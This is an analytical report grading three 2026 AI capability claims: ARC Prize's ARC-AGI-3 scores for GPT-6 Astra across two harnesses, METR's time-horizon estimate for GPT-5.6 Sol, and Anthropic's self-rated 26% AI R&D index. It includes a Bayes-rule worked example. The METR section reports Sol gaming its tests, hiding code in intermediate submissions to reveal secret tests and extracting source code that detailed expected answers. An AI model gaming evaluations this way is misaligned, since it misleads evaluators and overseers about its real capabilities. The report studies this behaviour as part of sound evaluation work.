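Three results from 2026 show how these tools work on real figures. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The grades in the table are our judgement, and none of the three organisations was involved in them. The Admiralty code applies to the published figure, while the probability is for a separate claim, chosen because a future test could settle it.

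| Published figure | Code | Claim that a test could settle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness | B2 | A second run with the same settings would score between 55% and 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours | B6 | If METR removed every opportunity to cheat, its estimate would be at least 5 hours | 90% |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | C6 | Outside raters using the same scale would find that Claude led a larger share in August 2026 than in February | 95% |

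### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays a turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the hidden tasks in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense long conversations.

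| Reasoning effort | Standard, score (%) | Provider Adapter, score (%) | Standard, cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter, cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one.

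OpenAI had already argued for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the features enabled, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A reasonable argument for including them is that people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But the Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the benchmark using that harness.

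Readers who saw only Astra's higher score could easily misjudge the improvement. According to The Next Web, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own launch coverage repeated it. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times as high, but part of the gain in the popular comparison came from the harness, not the model. The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain the difference between the harnesses, but people shared the scores without that explanation.

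ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This result comes from the Provider Adapter harness, so it doesn't show how efficient the model is in the Standard harness. The human data come from tests of about 500 members of the public, and the median for each level includes only people who completed it, which makes Astra's result more impressive than "median human" suggests.

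Outsiders can repeat the test only on the public tasks, which are harder than the hidden ones. ARC Prize applies a 15-point limit to outside submissions. By that limit, a score of 50% on the public tasks in the Standard harness would not have contradicted the 62.7% result.

The source gets a B because ARC Prize ran the test itself, published its method and does not sell the model. It does not get an A because few people can check its scores on hidden tasks, and because its documentation doesn't fully match its practice. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in its testing policy. The foundation may have made an exception for Astra, but readers cannot tell from the policy.

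The claim gets a 2. A 1 would require an independent measurement, but the neighbouring scores of 59.3% and 54.8% make 62.7% believable. Another grader might choose 3, because all twelve scores come from one organisation.

The 75% probability allows for luck, because the 62.7% score comes from a single run and is the highest of the six Standard scores. The model also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Either a little reasoning lowers scores in this harness, or scores vary a good deal by chance. A grader who favoured the second explanation might put the probability nearer 60%.

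A suitable label would be "ARC Prize measured 62.7% on hidden tasks in its standard harness, and 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's memory features. Other models' scores are comparable only with the result from the same harness."

### What a confirmation is worth

ARC Prize's use of OpenAI's features raises the wider question of how much a check should count when the checker relies on some of the developer's own equipment. Readers can answer it using Bayes' rule once they assign values to the checker's error rates. The numbers below are assumed, not measured.

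Suppose a developer announces a score, and a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that it would hold up in a sound test. An independent checker confirms 90% of true scores and 20% of false ones. If the checker confirms this score, the probability that it is true becomes

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.72/0.76 ≈ 0.95

Now suppose the checker uses the developer's harness. If a fault in that harness produced the false score, the checker will probably reproduce it. Assume that the checker still confirms 90% of true scores but now also confirms 60% of false ones:

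(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.72/0.84 ≈ 0.86

The independent confirmation, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, reduces the reader's doubt from 20% to about 5%. The other, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, reduces it only to 14%. If a shared harness were so faulty that the checker confirmed 90% of false scores as well as 90% of true ones, the reader's doubt would stay at 20%.

With these numbers, a failed check is also weaker evidence when the checker shares the harness. The probability that the original score is true falls to 33% if the independent checker gets a different score, but only to 50% if the checker with the shared harness does. Both checkers fail to confirm 10% of true scores, but the independent checker fails to confirm 80% of false ones, while the checker with the shared harness fails to confirm only 40%.

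Whether sharing a harness is a weakness depends on the claim. Anyone checking the claim that Astra scores 99.9% with OpenAI's features has to use them. But that score could mislead readers about how well Astra solves unfamiliar puzzles without such help, for which the Standard score is better evidence. ARC Prize supplied its own tasks in both cases, so its check was more independent than CAIS's re-run of SWE-Bench Pro, which used OpenAI's harness and the same faulty tasks.

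### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also did not have to rely on OpenAI's tasks, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

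METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
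| Count it as success | Over 270 | – |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives the right answer if Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated had it been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success assumes that Sol would have solved them all. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The interval then runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

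METR had faced the same choice with GPT-5.4, but that choice changed the estimate only from about 6 hours to about 13. For Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

An outsider could test the released version of Sol on other long tasks, but could not fully repeat METR's work. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, which can help reveal cheating, and a "railfree" version. An outsider would also have to decide which attempts counted as cheating. METR warns that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another harness might produce a different cheating rate as well as a different score.

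METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

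These conditions keep METR at a B. Its disclosures and its willingness to call its own estimates unreliable support that grade and might lead another grader to give it an A. A third might give this post a C because OpenAI had to approve it.

The number is a 6, which means nobody can yet judge whether 11.3 hours is right. Another grader could defend a 3, because the figure comes from METR's usual method and is a plausible advance on GPT-5.4's. Based on the other two estimates, the true figure could be much higher.

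The data still support a useful lower limit, because even the least favourable treatment gives an interval that starts at 5 hours. If METR closed every loophole, Sol might solve some of those tasks without cheating, which would raise the estimate. Undetected cheating is the main reason to doubt the limit, and a grader who suspected a lot of it might lower the probability from 90% to 75%.

METR also concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion needs its own grade because METR based it partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Anyone who cites it as an outside finding should mention that some of the evidence came from the developer.

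The label for the time horizon could be "METR could not measure this reliably because the model cheated, and its estimates range from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counts cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication."

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to build a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. No outsider took part in producing the figure, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

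The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as the level where AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4, the "leads" level, as the one where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, more than 90% at AL3 or AL4, and none at AL5.

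News reports made these figures harder to interpret. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude "also collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work". The 90% includes the 26%, but a reader might think the two are separate. Reports also differ on the starting point, which is less than 1% in February in Mint and 1% in March in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both may be right, but a reader needs to know which month the figure describes to calculate a rate of growth.

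The 26% depends on the line between "close direction" and "supervision", which two careful raters could draw in different places. More than 64% of the work was just below that line, so even a small bias would matter. Suppose 20% of the work was really at AL4 and 72% at AL3. If the rating model wrongly moved one AL3 item in twelve up a level and made no other mistakes, the index would show

20% + 72%/12 = 26%

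The rise since February is much harder to explain this way. If no work was really at AL4 in August and 92% was at AL3, the rating model would have had to wrongly rate 28% of the AL3 items as AL4 for the index to reach 26%. At the same error rate, the index could have stayed below 1% in February only if less than 4% of the work was at AL3 that month. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic's staff were already using its models enough for the company to survey them about that use for its February risk report. The argument would fail if Anthropic had changed the rating model between the two months, or if the later records described Claude's role more fully.

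METR's study of Anthropic's pace offers some outside support for the direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded that AI caused most of the recent acceleration and that its contribution was growing, and that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

The same study found that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. But these answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at only 1.9 times their former rate. Individual productivity differs from the pace of a whole company, but the gap between the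 two figures is a reason not to take the 12 literally.

METR did not check the 26% figure, and the data it used also came from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The study therefore supports the direction of the index but gives no basis for judging its level.

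Anthropic's interests don't settle the matter, because the company has reasons to favour both a high figure and a low one. KSL reported in November that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome signs of rapid automation. But a high figure can also encourage regulators to intervene. METR had found that one of Anthropic's public risk reports understated how much its progress was speeding up, so readers cannot assume that the company always exaggerates on this subject.

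The source gets a C because METR found serious weaknesses in two of Anthropic's earlier reports on closely related questions. Another grader might choose F, since this was the first edition of the index and nobody has checked its figures. The claim gets a 6 because there is no second measurement of the 26%. A grader who gave more weight to METR's study might choose 3. The claim that the share rose between February and August, which has the 95% probability, could reasonably get a 2. A grader who thought Anthropic might have changed its records or its rating model could lower that probability to 85%.

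The figure could carry this label: "Anthropic's own models produced this figure from internal records, and no outsider has checked it. A separate study by METR also found that AI's contribution to Anthropic's research was growing."

### What each figure can be used for

The three results rank in opposite orders by code and by probability, from ARC Prize's score, with the best code and the lowest probability, to Anthropic's figure, with the worst code and the highest probability. This is because the claims differ in how much they assert. Showing that a share rose from almost nothing takes much less evidence than showing that a score would fall within a 15-point range. Printing the probabilities without the claims would make Anthropic's figure look the most reliable of the three.

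ARC Prize's scores are the best checked, but they were also the ones from which people drew a false comparison. Another run of the Standard test would cost about $26,000 at the published price and would show how much the score varies by chance, but it would not help readers who compare results from different harnesses. Printing the harness's name beside each score would help them and cost almost nothing.

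METR was open about its doubts, but its 11.3-hour estimate is not a sound basis for ranking Sol against other models. Running the same tasks more often would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't settle how to count the cheating. To settle that, METR would have to repair the tasks or write new ones. Until then, an official deciding on safeguards could use the lower limit of 5 hours, but should allow that the model may be able to do far more.

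The index can already help an official judge whether AI is taking over more of Anthropic's research, even though its level is uncertain. Someone with access could check the level fairly easily. METR's embedded evaluators could draw 200 work items at random and rate them without seeing the model's ratings. If they put 26% at AL4, the margin of error would be about 6 points, precise enough to tell 26% from 15%. A second person would also need to rate some of the items, because a more exact percentage would mean little if the two raters often disagreed about who was leading.
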